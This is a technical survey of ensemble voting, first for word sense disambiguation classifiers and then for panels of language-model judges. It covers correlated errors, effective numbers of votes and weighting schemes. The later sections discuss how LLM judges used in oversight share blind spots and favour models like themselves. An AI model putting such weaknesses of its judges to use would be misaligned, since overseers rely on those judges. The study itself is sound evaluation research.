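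Each network scored every sense, and the program added the two networks' scores. The sense with the highest total can be one that neither network scored highest. In the paper's example for the adjective "hard", the local network scores the three senses 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the topical network scores them 0.4, 0.0 and 0.6. The local network would choose the second sense and the topical network the third, but the totals are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, so the program chooses the first.

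On "line", the local network was right 71% of the time and the topical network 78%. Adding their scores raised accuracy to 87%. The correlation between the two networks' errors was only 0.07. At that correlation, at least one network should be right on about 92% of the sentences, so the combination captured most of the available gain. It removed about two fifths of the better network's errors, compared with a quarter for Pedersen's nine overlapping classifiers.

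The 349 sentences about queues and formations show how the errors cancelled. The local network mistook 31 of them for the "cord" sense and 21 for the "text" sense, while the topical network mistook 8 for "cord" and 52 for "text". Adding the two networks' scores resulted in 11 "cord" errors and 26 "text" errors. Each count was slightly higher than the better network's and much lower than the worse network's.

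Combining the two networks in the same way did not help with "hard". The local network alone was right 82% of the time, the topical network 64% and the combination 81%. The correlation between their errors was still low, at 0.14, but the topical network was so much weaker that it often pulled the total towards a wrong sense. Towell and Voorhees suggest that the noun next to an adjective may settle its meaning almost completely, so that more distant words only add confusion. Combining different kinds of evidence therefore helps only if each kind is reasonably good. Which kind is better may depend on the collection as well as the word. *Exploring automatic word sense disambiguation with decision lists and the Web* found that topical clues worked well for nouns in one collection, while local clues were better for every part of speech in another.

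### Combining dictionaries, topics and grammar

Pedersen's classifiers all used neighbouring words as evidence. Other researchers combined more varied kinds of evidence. Their scores are not comparable with his or with each other's, because the programs were tested on different senses in different texts, but each project shows what its sources contributed.

*Combining Unsupervised Lexical Knowledge Methods for Word Sense Disambiguation*, by Rigau, Atserias and Agirre, describes a program that chooses the intended sense of a word in a dictionary definition. For example, a Spanish dictionary defines "bonsai" as a kind of *planta*, a word for which it lists thirteen senses. Eight rules of thumb each score the possible senses. The program divides each rule's scores by that rule's highest score, so that its top sense always gets 1, then adds up the scores for each sense and chooses the sense with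 the largest total. No rule has a learned weight, but a rule that gives all the senses similar scores has little effect on the result.

On 382 definitions from the Spanish dictionary, the sum was right 83% of the time. The best rule that could answer every case, which simply chose the first sense listed, was right 75% of the time. On 111 definitions from a small French dictionary, the sum scored 82% and the first-listed sense 78%. To see what each rule added, Rigau and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the Spanish results:

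| Rule for choosing a sense | Cases it could answer | Right when it answered | Sum without this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word has only one sense | 16% | 100% | 79% |
| First sense listed | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Same subject label | 2% | 100% | 82% |
| Words shared by the definitions | 56% | 79% | 81% |
| Words that often occur together | 95% | 65% | 81% |
| Words that keep similar company | 97% | 66% | 81% |
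| Similar broad categories of meaning | 94% | 63% | 81% |
| Closeness in a hierarchy of concepts | 89% | 57% | 77% |

The last rule was the least accurate, but removing it lowered the combined score by six points, more than removing any other rule except the one that picks the first-listed sense. It used a bilingual dictionary to link Spanish words to WordNet, an English database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and measured how far apart two concepts were. The two rules based on which words occur together were more accurate, but removing either lowered the score by only two points. Both used the same word counts from the same dictionary, so either could probably make up for the loss of the other.

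Wilks and Stevenson identified word senses in running English text, where words had an average of nearly eight senses each. Choosing the sense by overlapping definitions was right 58% of the time, by subject codes 55%, and by rules about which kinds of thing a verb or adjective goes with 57%. Always choosing the first sense in the dictionary would have been right 50% of the time. A plain vote of the three sources was right 59% of the time, and a learned combination 70%.

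The vote's small gain does not prove that the sources shared their errors. On a two-way choice, three independent voters this accurate would reach only 60%. With eight senses, independent mistakes should coincide less often, and if they never coincided, a vote with random tie-breaking would reach about 71%. The result is lower than would be expected from independent voters, but voting among three weak sources could add little in any case.

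The learned combination was a decision list, a set of if-then rules that the program derived from 1,821 labelled examples. One rule might accept a sense if the word was a noun and the subject codes strongly favoured that sense. The program could therefore rely on a source for some words and not for others. Like their larger system described earlier, it also used evidence that the three sources lacked, so the extra 11 points do not measure the value of learned weights alone. The test covered only 200 words, so the 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Earlier programs had used weights set by hand. Stevenson and Wilks report that one of these, by Harley and Glennon at Cambridge, added the weighted results of four methods and got 78% of words right on a different dictionary.

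The larger follow-up by Stevenson and Wilks shows why a source's average accuracy can mislead. The rules about which words go together were the weakest source overall, but they scored 76% on verbs, better than definitions or subject codes. They provided no evidence on adverbs. The learned combination beat each individual source on nouns, verbs and adjectives, but it scored 71% on adverbs, where subject codes alone scored 86%, so even a program that learns when to rely on each source can override a good one.

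### Varying the evidence or the algorithm

The members of an ensemble can differ in the evidence they use or in their learning algorithms. Pedersen kept the algorithm fixed because he believed varying the context would help more. His comparison of similar and varied windows shows that varying the evidence helped, but he never tested an ensemble of different algorithms.

Combining different kinds of evidence can help even without a vote. *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources to Disambiguate Word Sense*, by Ng and Lee, gave a single classifier four kinds of clue about "interest", using almost the same collection of sentences as Pedersen. Short phrases around the word gave 80% accuracy, the grammar of the word and its neighbours 77%, an unordered list of other words in the sentence 62%, and the verb that took "interest" as its object 44%. With all four, the classifier scored 87%. The phrase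 "in the interest of" shows why the kinds of clue differ, because it always signals the "advantage" sense, while "in", "the" and "of" occur with every sense and so are useless as separate words.

Changing the algorithm but not the evidence made less difference to accuracy on "line". *Comparative Experiments on Disambiguating Word Senses* cites an early study in which three methods used the words in the current and previous sentences. A Bayesian classifier scored 71%, a method that compared word counts 72%, and a neural network 76%. The three may still have made different mistakes, in which case a vote among them might have helped.

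Ng later returned to the question with a different co-author, also named Lee. Lee and Ng (2002), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Knowledge Sources and Learning Algorithms*, tested four kinds of clue with four algorithms on 73 words. The best result, 65.4%, came from one algorithm using all the clues. The best entry in a public competition on the same test had combined several algorithms and scored 64.2%. The comparison supports Pedersen's preference for varied evidence, but Lee and Ng's other results show that the algorithm mattered too. Given only short phrases, including rare ones, the winning algorithm scored 60.5% and naive Bayes 39.5%. Naive Bayes also scored lower with all four kinds of clue (53.4%) than with parts of speech alone (58.0%), but its score with all four rose to 61.6% when Lee and Ng removed the rare clues.

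If algorithms use the same clues so differently, they may also fail on different sentences, which would make a vote among them worthwhile. *Modeling Consensus* (Florian and Yarowsky, 2002) reports substantial gains from combining six classifiers with different structures. Designers therefore have reason to vary both the evidence and the algorithm.

Rosales and Miret (2025) made a similar comparison with language models in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* They gave yes-or-no questions to six older models, three from OpenAI's GPT series and three from Meta's Llama series. One kind of ensemble took the majority vote of a single model's answers to three rewordings of a question. The other took the majority vote of three models' answers to the same wording. For the GPT models, voting across rewordings scored 1.4 points below the best member on average, and voting across models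 scored 3.7 points below. For the Llama models, voting across rewordings scored 11.1 points above the best member, and voting across models scored 10.5 points below.

Rosales and Miret conclude that varying the interpretation works better, but their results support this only weakly. Many of the Llama members scored under 10% on yes-or-no questions, far below chance, probably because their replies often contained no answer the scoring program could recognise, so voting may mainly have recovered missing answers. The GPT models differed widely in accuracy, and a vote with equal weights let weaker models overrule GPT-4. On two of the three question sets, GPT-4 beat every ensemble of GPT models with a single answer to each original question. A fairer test would compare ensembles whose members are equally accurate, as Pedersen's two groups of nine for "interest" nearly were.

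## Weighted votes in the Senseval-2 competition

Pedersen gave his nine classifiers equal votes, and his one attempt at weighting them made the results worse. In 2002, groups at Stanford and Johns Hopkins reported on ensembles whose weights they had learned from labelled examples. Both groups used data from Senseval-2, a public competition in 2001 in which programs chose dictionary senses for a fixed set of words. Florian and Yarowsky counted 73 words in its English task, with an average of nearly 11 senses and about 118 labelled training examples per word.

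### Combining 23 student programs

The Stanford ensemble began with 23 word-sense programs, each written by a student in a language-processing class. Most used some variant of naive Bayes. Klein, Toutanova and colleagues report in *Combining Heterogeneous Classifiers for Word-Sense Disambiguation* that the best of the 23 would have scored 61.2% in the competition, enough for sixth place. The choice of algorithm affected accuracy less than details such as how many neighbouring words a program read. Windows of about five words usually did badly, while very narrow and very wide ones did well.

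Each of the 23 programs was among the five best on at least one word, so Klein and colleagues built a separate ensemble for each word. They trained the programs on three quarters of each word's examples, tested them on the remaining quarter, and repeated this with five random splits. The programs with the highest average accuracy formed that word's ensemble. They then tried three ways of combining the chosen programs' votes.

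The first was a plain majority, with ties going to the more frequent sense.

The second method gives each member a weight λᵢ of zero or more, and a sense's score is the total weight of the members that chose it. Expectation-maximisation sets the weights so that the right senses of the training examples get high scores. Dawid and Skene used the same procedure when the right answers were unknown, but here they are known, and the procedure estimates how much credit each member should get for them. It starts with equal weights, so in the first round the members that got an example right split one unit of credit equally. If only one of seven members was right, it gets the whole unit, and if all seven were right, each gets a seventh. A member's new weight is its share of all the credit, so it gains most by being right when the others are wrong. Later rounds divide the credit in proportion to the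 current weights, which favours members that already have larger weights. Klein and colleagues stopped after one round because further rounds made the results worse.

The third method is a maximum-entropy model, which gives sense s the probability

exp(v(s)) / Σ exp(v(t)), summed over all senses t,

where v(s) is the total weight of the members that chose s. The sense with the largest total still wins, so this is also a weighted vote. But its weights can be negative, in which case a member's vote lowers the score of the sense it chose.

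| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single program | 61.2% |
| Majority of seven | 61.5% |
| Weighted vote of seven, no negative weights | 62.7% |
| Maximum-entropy model with seven members | 63.2% |
| Method and number of members chosen for each word | 63.9% |

Equal voting scored only 0.3 points higher than the best single program, and maximum-entropy weighting added another 1.7. The per-word choice scored higher still, using only held-out training examples. Klein and colleagues picked the best single program and the best fixed combination by their test scores, which gives those two a slight advantage.

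### Why a useful voter can get a negative weight

When voters are independent, log-odds weights are negative only for voters that are usually wrong. Klein and colleagues found that the maximum-entropy model often assigned negative weights. The negative weights seemed to turn poor classifiers into "error masks" that cancelled mistakes shared by other classifiers.

A two-way choice shows how this can happen. Suppose voter A is right on 80 of 100 questions and voter B on 60, and B is wrong on all 20 questions that A gets wrong. They agree on 80 questions and are right on 60 of those, so A is right 75% of the time when they agree and every time they disagree. B's agreement therefore lowers the chance that A is right from 80% to 75%, even though B is right more often than not.

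A third voter, C, is right 78% of the time and is independent of A and B. The best rule is to follow C when A and B agree, and to follow A when A and B disagree. This rule is right 82% of the time, compared with 80% for A alone and 76% for a plain majority of the three. A weighted vote can reproduce it only if B's weight is negative.

Some of the student programs may have worked like program B in this respect. Klein and colleagues describe a flaw in naive Bayes programs that make too little allowance for words they have never seen with a given sense. When the training set is small and one sense dominates, such a program chooses the most common sense regardless of context. If better programs also choose that sense too often, subtracting the flawed program's vote would correct them.

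### Too few examples for finer weights

Klein and colleagues had planned a separate weight for every combination of program, chosen sense and correct sense, because a program might be reliable when it chooses one sense of "bar" and unreliable when it chooses another. With seven programs and 11 senses, they would have had to estimate about 850 weights from roughly 118 examples. Most of the combinations occurred once or never in the training data, so they settled for one weight per program.

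Even one weight per program could overfit, meaning that the weights reflected accidents of the training examples and did not help on new ones. The maximum-entropy model with seven members was more accurate than a plain majority vote on "circuit" (79% versus 66%) but less accurate on "sense" (51% versus 64%). Each word had only a few dozen test examples, so chance accounts for some of these differences. A plain majority vote has no weights to overfit, so it was a useful option for words with too little training data.

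Klein and colleagues therefore used held-out examples to choose the method for each word and how many members to include. Their choice was the best available on the test for 54% of the words. Choosing perfectly would have raised the overall score from 63.9% to 66.1%. However, 66.1% overstates what a better selection method could achieve, because the highest of several scores on a small test is partly due to luck.

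### Why larger ensembles stopped helping

As Klein and colleagues added programs in order of accuracy, the score of the majority vote rose and then fell, because weaker programs began to outvote better ones. The two weighted methods declined less because they could give the weaker programs little influence.

The version that Stanford entered in the competition had nevertheless benefited from large ensembles. Ilhan, Kamvar and colleagues describe it in *Combining Heterogeneous Classifiers for Word-Sense Disambiguation*. It used between five and 15 members, scored 61.7% and finished fourth. It ranked the programs poorly because there were so few held-out examples per word that many programs had exactly the same score, and on "collaborate" all 23 tied. It broke ties by the order in which the programs appeared in a file, so a good program could end up far down the list. Only a large ensemble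 would include that program, and learned weights could then give it the influence it deserved.

In the revised version, Klein and colleagues broke ties by accuracy across all words. Good programs now reliably made the top seven, and adding more members no longer helped. The better rankings raised the final score from 61.7% to 63.9%. The revised score may be slightly too high because the team already knew the first version's test results.

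Overall accuracy was useful for breaking ties, but on its own it predicted poorly how the programs would rank on each word in the test. The ranking it gave had a correlation of only 0.08 with the actual ranking. Ranking the programs by accuracy on the word itself, with overall accuracy as the tie-breaker, raised the correlation to 0.63.

### Independent errors and difficult words

Ilhan and colleagues report that at least one of the students' programs was right on 82.6% of the test examples, many more than any vote got right. To find out when a vote would help, Klein and colleagues calculated the fraction of errors that each pair of programs did not share, and averaged it over all pairs in the ensemble. They counted these unshared errors as independent.

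The share of independent errors was between about 35% and 45% for every size of ensemble. It started to fall when a fourth program joined, as did the accuracy of majority voting, while the weighted methods kept improving for longer. The share rose again when the weakest programs joined, but only because they made scattered mistakes of their own. A program that guessed at random would also make many errors that no other program made, so independent errors are valuable only when the members are reasonably accurate.

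Unlike the error correlation ρ, this measure does not correct for errors that coincide by chance. Two unrelated programs that are each wrong 40% of the time will both be wrong on 16% of examples by chance. A high share of common errors may therefore mean only that the programs are inaccurate.

The other factor was the word's difficulty, judged by how often its most frequent sense was right. For "solemn", that sense was right 96% of the time. The majority, weighted and maximum-entropy votes also scored 96%, so combining the programs was no more accurate than always choosing the most frequent sense.

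Klein and colleagues combine the two factors by subtracting the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent sense from the independent share of errors. The higher the result for a word, the more a majority vote of seven classifiers tended to improve on their average accuracy. They call the pattern loose but clear. The pattern is less useful for deciding whether to build an ensemble, because a vote can be more accurate than the average member and still less accurate than the best one. The combined number also hides how much each factor contributes.

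### Six classifiers in four languages

Florian and Yarowsky designed their ensemble so that its six classifiers would use the same evidence in different ways. That evidence was the surrounding words, short phrases next to the ambiguous word, and grammatical relations such as a verb's object. Three of the classifiers combine evidence from the whole context: an enhanced naive Bayes classifier, a cosine classifier that compares word counts, and BayesRatio, which uses likelihood ratios. A decision list and a transformation-based learner apply learned rules. The sixth, MMVC, estimates the probability of each sense and then makes a correction before choosing one.

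The classifiers relied on different parts of that evidence. Removing the unordered surrounding words reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes by 14.7%, but reduced the transformation-based learner's by only 0.5%. The two rule-based classifiers depended more on the words and phrases next to the ambiguous word. Using different algorithms can therefore have much the same effect as giving classifiers different clues.

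On the Senseval-2 English data, two classifiers chose the same sense 71.7% of the time on average. BayesRatio and the transformation-based learner agreed least, at 63%, while BayesRatio and cosine agreed on just over 80%. Florian and Yarowsky concluded that the outputs were not strongly correlated. But the classifiers were right only about 65% of the time. With independent errors, two of them would have agreed on at most about 54% of examples, even if they always chose the same wrong sense when both were wrong, so their errors must have overlapped considerably. Florian and Yarowsky expected some overlap, since all classifiers tend to fail on the harder examples.

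They combined the outputs in four main ways:

- Averaging takes the mean of the probabilities that the classifiers give each sense.
- Rank-based combination ignores the probabilities and uses only their order. A classifier's first choice gets one point, its second choice half a point, its third a third of a point, and so on.
- Voting counts only first choices.
- Stacking combines the combinations. Florian and Yarowsky averaged the outputs of the rank-based method and two weighted votes.

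The methods can produce different results when one classifier is overconfident. Suppose naive Bayes gives sense A a probability of 98% and sense B 2%, while each of two other classifiers gives A 30%, B 60% and a third sense 10%. A wins under averaging, with 53% against 41% for B, but B wins under voting, by two votes to one, and under ranking, by 2.5 points to 2. Florian and Yarowsky note that naive Bayes often produces such extreme probabilities when training data is sparse.

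The next table gives the percentage of examples each method got right. The first five columns of scores come from cross-validation on the training data, where the combinations did not include the cosine classifier. The last two come from the official test data, which Florian and Yarowsky used only once, after settling on the final system.

| Data | Best member | Average | Plain vote | Ranks | Stacking | Best member, official test | Stacking, official test |
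|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Senseval-1 | 81.1 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| English, Senseval-2 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 62.5 | 66.5 |
| Spanish | 68.8 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| Basque | 71.2 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 76.7 |
| Swedish | 68.0 | 68.2 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 71.9 |

The stacked system beat the best previously published result on all five official tests. Its lead over the best member was smallest for Basque (1.1 points) and the older English data (2.6), and ranged from 2.8 to 4.0 points on the others. In the Basque and older English data, always choosing the most frequent sense was right about 63% of the time, but in the other three it was right less than half the time. This fits the Stanford finding that combining classifiers helps more with harder words.

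Counting votes or ranks usually worked better than averaging probabilities, especially for Spanish and Swedish. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues had found in *On Combining Classifiers* (1998) that adding probabilities beat the other rules they compared. The results may differ because of how well the classifiers estimated their probabilities. Counting votes or ranks keeps an overconfident classifier from dominating the combined result.

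Learned weights made little difference. When Florian and Yarowsky weighted each vote by the classifier's accuracy, the score rose by 0.3 or 0.4 points on the two English datasets and the Swedish one, and fell by 0.1 on Spanish and Basque. Most of the improvement over the best single classifier came from the plain vote. This may be because their classifiers had similar accuracy, between 62% and 67% on the Senseval-2 English data, so the log-odds formula would have given independent voters nearly equal weights. Weights mattered more for the Stanford programs, which varied much more in quality.

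Fitting separate weights for each word did not help much. When Florian and Yarowsky weighted the averaged probabilities on the Senseval-2 English data, separate weights gave 68.1% and a single set for all words gave 68.0%. A single set can be estimated from thousands of examples, so it is much less likely to overfit.

### The most valuable members

To measure what each classifier contributed, Florian and Yarowsky removed one at a time from the group of six and recorded the change in accuracy. The transformation-based learner contributed the most on average across the four languages, although it was not the most accurate classifier on any dataset and was the least accurate in Spanish. It relied less on the surrounding words than naive Bayes did, which probably helped it correctly classify some examples that the others missed. When training examples were scarce, it and the decision list contributed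 the most.

Even with such varied members, unanimous votes were often wrong. Florian and Yarowsky tested a system that answered only when all the classifiers agreed. On the Senseval-2 English test, its answers were right 83.4% of the time, and these right answers covered 43% of all examples. The classifiers therefore agreed on about 52% of examples and were unanimously wrong on nearly 9% of all examples. No choice of positive weights can correct a unanimous mistake. Some of these cases may be errors in the answer key, but the figure roughly indicates how much error the members shared.

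### Weights depend on examples like the test

Both groups could learn weights because the competition supplied labelled examples of the test words in the same kind of sentences as the test. They also kept some of those examples out of the classifiers' training. Florian and Yarowsky trained on three fifths of the examples, estimated the weights on another fifth and measured accuracy on the remaining fifth. Estimating the weights on the classifiers' training sentences would have given too much weight to a classifier that had merely memorised them.

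A negative weight is especially sensitive to a change in the examples. With voters A, B and C, the best rule counts B's agreement with A as evidence against their answer, because B shares all of A's mistakes. Suppose that on new questions each voter is as accurate as before, but B's mistakes are no longer related to A's. The old rule is now right only 76% of the time, down from 82% and worse than following A alone. Checking each voter's accuracy would not reveal the problem, since all three accuracies are unchanged. A developer would need new labelled examples that show which mistakes occur together. Training a language model on an ensemble's score can change which mistakes occur together, because it changes the answers the ensemble scores.

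Labelled examples were also expensive. Florian and Yarowsky had 37,730 for training, but these covered only 234 words across the four languages. Researchers now usually give a language model the sentence with a list of possible senses and ask it to choose one. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, found that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 chose correctly 97% of the time for 20 words with broad, clearly different senses. Philippov and colleagues tested finer distinctions and found that the leading language models scored roughly ten points higher than the best previously published specialised system, which scored about 85%. Their own much smaller model, trained on labels produced by GPT-5.5, scored 90.5% and cost about 13 cents per million words classified.

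## Nine language-model judges worth about two independent votes

Developers often ask several language models to judge the same text and take the majority verdict, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli measured how much the mistakes of nine such judges overlapped. Nobody wrote the test items to fool the judges or trained a model against their verdicts, so the experiment shows how much correlated errors alone weaken a majority vote.

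### The judges and their tasks

The nine judges came from seven model families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. All date from 2024 or 2025. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Two dogs are running along a beach" implies "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The dogs are asleep" and neither implies nor contradicts "The dogs are chasing a ball".

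Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. MNLI and SNLI use the three labels above, while AlphaNLI asks which of two possible explanations is more plausible. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The judges also compared pairs of answers on 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. This task is the closest to scoring a policy's answers.

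### Measuring the overlap

Kohli scored each judge's verdicts as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between these scores for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.39. The judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average. Two judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 11% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 19% at a correlation of 0.39.

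Nine judges with this correlation are worth 2.18 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of votes. Five would have been worth 1.96, so the last four added about a fifth of a vote. The figure was 2.35 on SNLI, 2.48 on AlphaNLI and 1.99 on RewardBench. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the judges' answers hardly changed the effective number of votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72% to 69%.

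A much larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three collections and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also show that the estimate depends on how error is defined. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, judges that pick the second or the third are equally wrong by the usual measure, although they differ from people in different ways. Two measures that compare the judges with the full spread of human labels gave estimates of 2.3 to 3.8 and 4.2 to 6.5 votes.

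Some of the correlation comes from items that are hard for everyone. Kohli drew ten labels at random from each MNLI item's hundred human labels. The draws are independent for any given item, but they were worth only 5.8 independent votes because all annotators make more errors on ambiguous items. The comparison with the judges' 2.18 also favors the humans, since the answer key is the majority view of the same people.

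### What independent judges would have scored

To turn the correlation into lost accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel with the same individual error rates but no other connection between its members:

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed.
2. For each judge in each group, count how often it gives each label when a particular label is right.
3. For every item, draw each judge's vote separately at those rates and take the majority.
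4. Repeat this 10,000 times per item and average the results.

The simulated panel was right on about 94% of MNLI items, and the real panel on 72.0%. Shared difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% when Kohli used ten groups of items instead of three.

However, human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard an item is for language models. An item on which people agree may still mislead most models, and the simulation would count that shared failure as a lack of independence. The 94% is therefore a benchmark for judges without common weaknesses, and better vote-counting may be unable to reach it.

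### What unanimity means

The simulation goes furthest astray in how much confidence it places in lopsided votes. On MNLI, 889 of the 1,000 items drew votes for at most two labels:

| Split of the nine votes | Items | Majority right | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 63% | 99% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 65% | 94% |
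| 5–4 | 116 | 47% | 72% |

The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9.1%. Kohli puts the rate for independent judges at about 0.02%. On another 22 items all nine judges were wrong but did not all choose the same wrong label.

When all nine judges agreed, their answer was about as reliable as one that two independent judges agreed on. If two independent judges are each right 67.5% of the time, the average for the nine, and their mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong labels, they agree on the right label 45.6% of the time and on a wrong one 5.3% of the time. They are therefore right about 90% of the time when they agree.

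Unanimous verdicts were still the most reliable. In the earlier model, where voters sometimes copy a single draw, unanimous verdicts were less reliable than eight-to-one splits, but that was not true of these judges. A developer could reasonably send split votes to a human first, but about one in eleven of the unanimous verdicts would still be wrong, and looking for disagreement would not catch them.

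Some of these mistakes are defensible readings. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of the human annotators chose the panel's answer, and 36 of the 51 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the overlap, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

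Ignoring the overlap between judges can also distort comparisons between systems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers, a test that counted every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

Without a reference text, the judges on a fact-checking panel can likewise all miss the same false claim. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring how often this happens and checking high-risk approvals against outside evidence.

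### Better than the average judge but not the best

Panels of judges had looked more promising in 2024. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human annotators was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel also cost about one seventh as much. Much of the difference in agreement came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its score to 0.73.

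Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, and they also list each panel member's score. Kohli is therefore not quite right to reply that this work compared panels with the average judge, which a panel beats easily. Their panel beat its best member on two of three question sets, by 0.014 and 0.004, and lost to it on the third by 0.006. It had a clearer lead in ranking chatbots by human users' preferences.

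The two sets of results are compatible. A vote removes mistakes that only a minority of the judges make, so it usually beats a typical judge. But it overrules the best judge whenever most of the others share a mistake that the best one avoids. On MNLI the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, the panel 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%. The best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points on SNLI, 2.5 on AlphaNLI and 2.8 on RewardBench. The members of the 2024 panel were close in quality, so outvoting any one of them risked less accuracy.

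Chen found a similar pattern across all 455 possible three-model panels from a pool of 15 models. Some majorities beat their panel's best member, but most did not. On average, the majority scored 10 points below the panel's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points below on an easier one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time and the best model was right 91% of the time, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

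A low effective number of votes does not guarantee this outcome. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt checked labels for online shopping data. They were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single combination. A developer also needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best. Without them, the realistic alternative to a panel is a judge chosen by reputation, which may be only average.

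### Why models make the same mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies did not help in Kohli's test. Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, and together they were worth 1.93 votes, less than the average of 2.09 for all possible groups of seven. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, while the two same-company pairs were at 0.44. Company mattered more among the shopping-data judges, whose average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families.

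Accuracy seems to be part of the explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On a public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices.

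Unlike this measure, Kohli's correlation shows only whether two judges fail on the same items, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Both matter in a vote with more than two options.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what made two models agree on wrong answers. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture 8 and higher accuracy 5. When both models in one pair were wrong, they chose the same option more than 99% of the time, though they came from different companies with no publicly stated connection.

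Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy even between models from different developers.

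The cause is still uncertain. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. Shared training text is a plausible cause, but neither study varied it. Errors in the answer keys may also contribute. When the key is wrong and two models give the same right answer, both studies count a shared mistake. Such cases make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

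Language-model judges also favor models that make mistakes like their own. Goel and colleagues found this in all nine models they had judge other models' answers, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

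If company names are a poor guide to diversity, developers can choose judges by their measured errors. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, usually dropping a top judge that duplicated another and adding one from the lower half of the ranking. The panels' effective size rose by 25% to 56% on one of the study's broader measures, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the small accuracy gain may be partly luck.

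### Reweighting the votes

Kohli tried three alternatives to equal votes. One was the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key. The second weighted each judge by its accuracy on other labelled items. The third used the correlations to give less weight to judges whose errors duplicated those of others. The table gives the percentage of items each method got right:

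| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Correlation-based weights | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Independent judges (simulated) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The first two alternatives closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel. Correlation-based weights closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, probably because they overfitted, as some of the weights in the Stanford word-sense ensemble did.

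The results do not support Kohli's general conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from judges worth about two. Giving the best judge all the weight is also a weighted vote, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Identifying that judge requires labelled items, but so does calculating accuracy weights. The accuracy weights changed the results little because they were nearly equal. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%.

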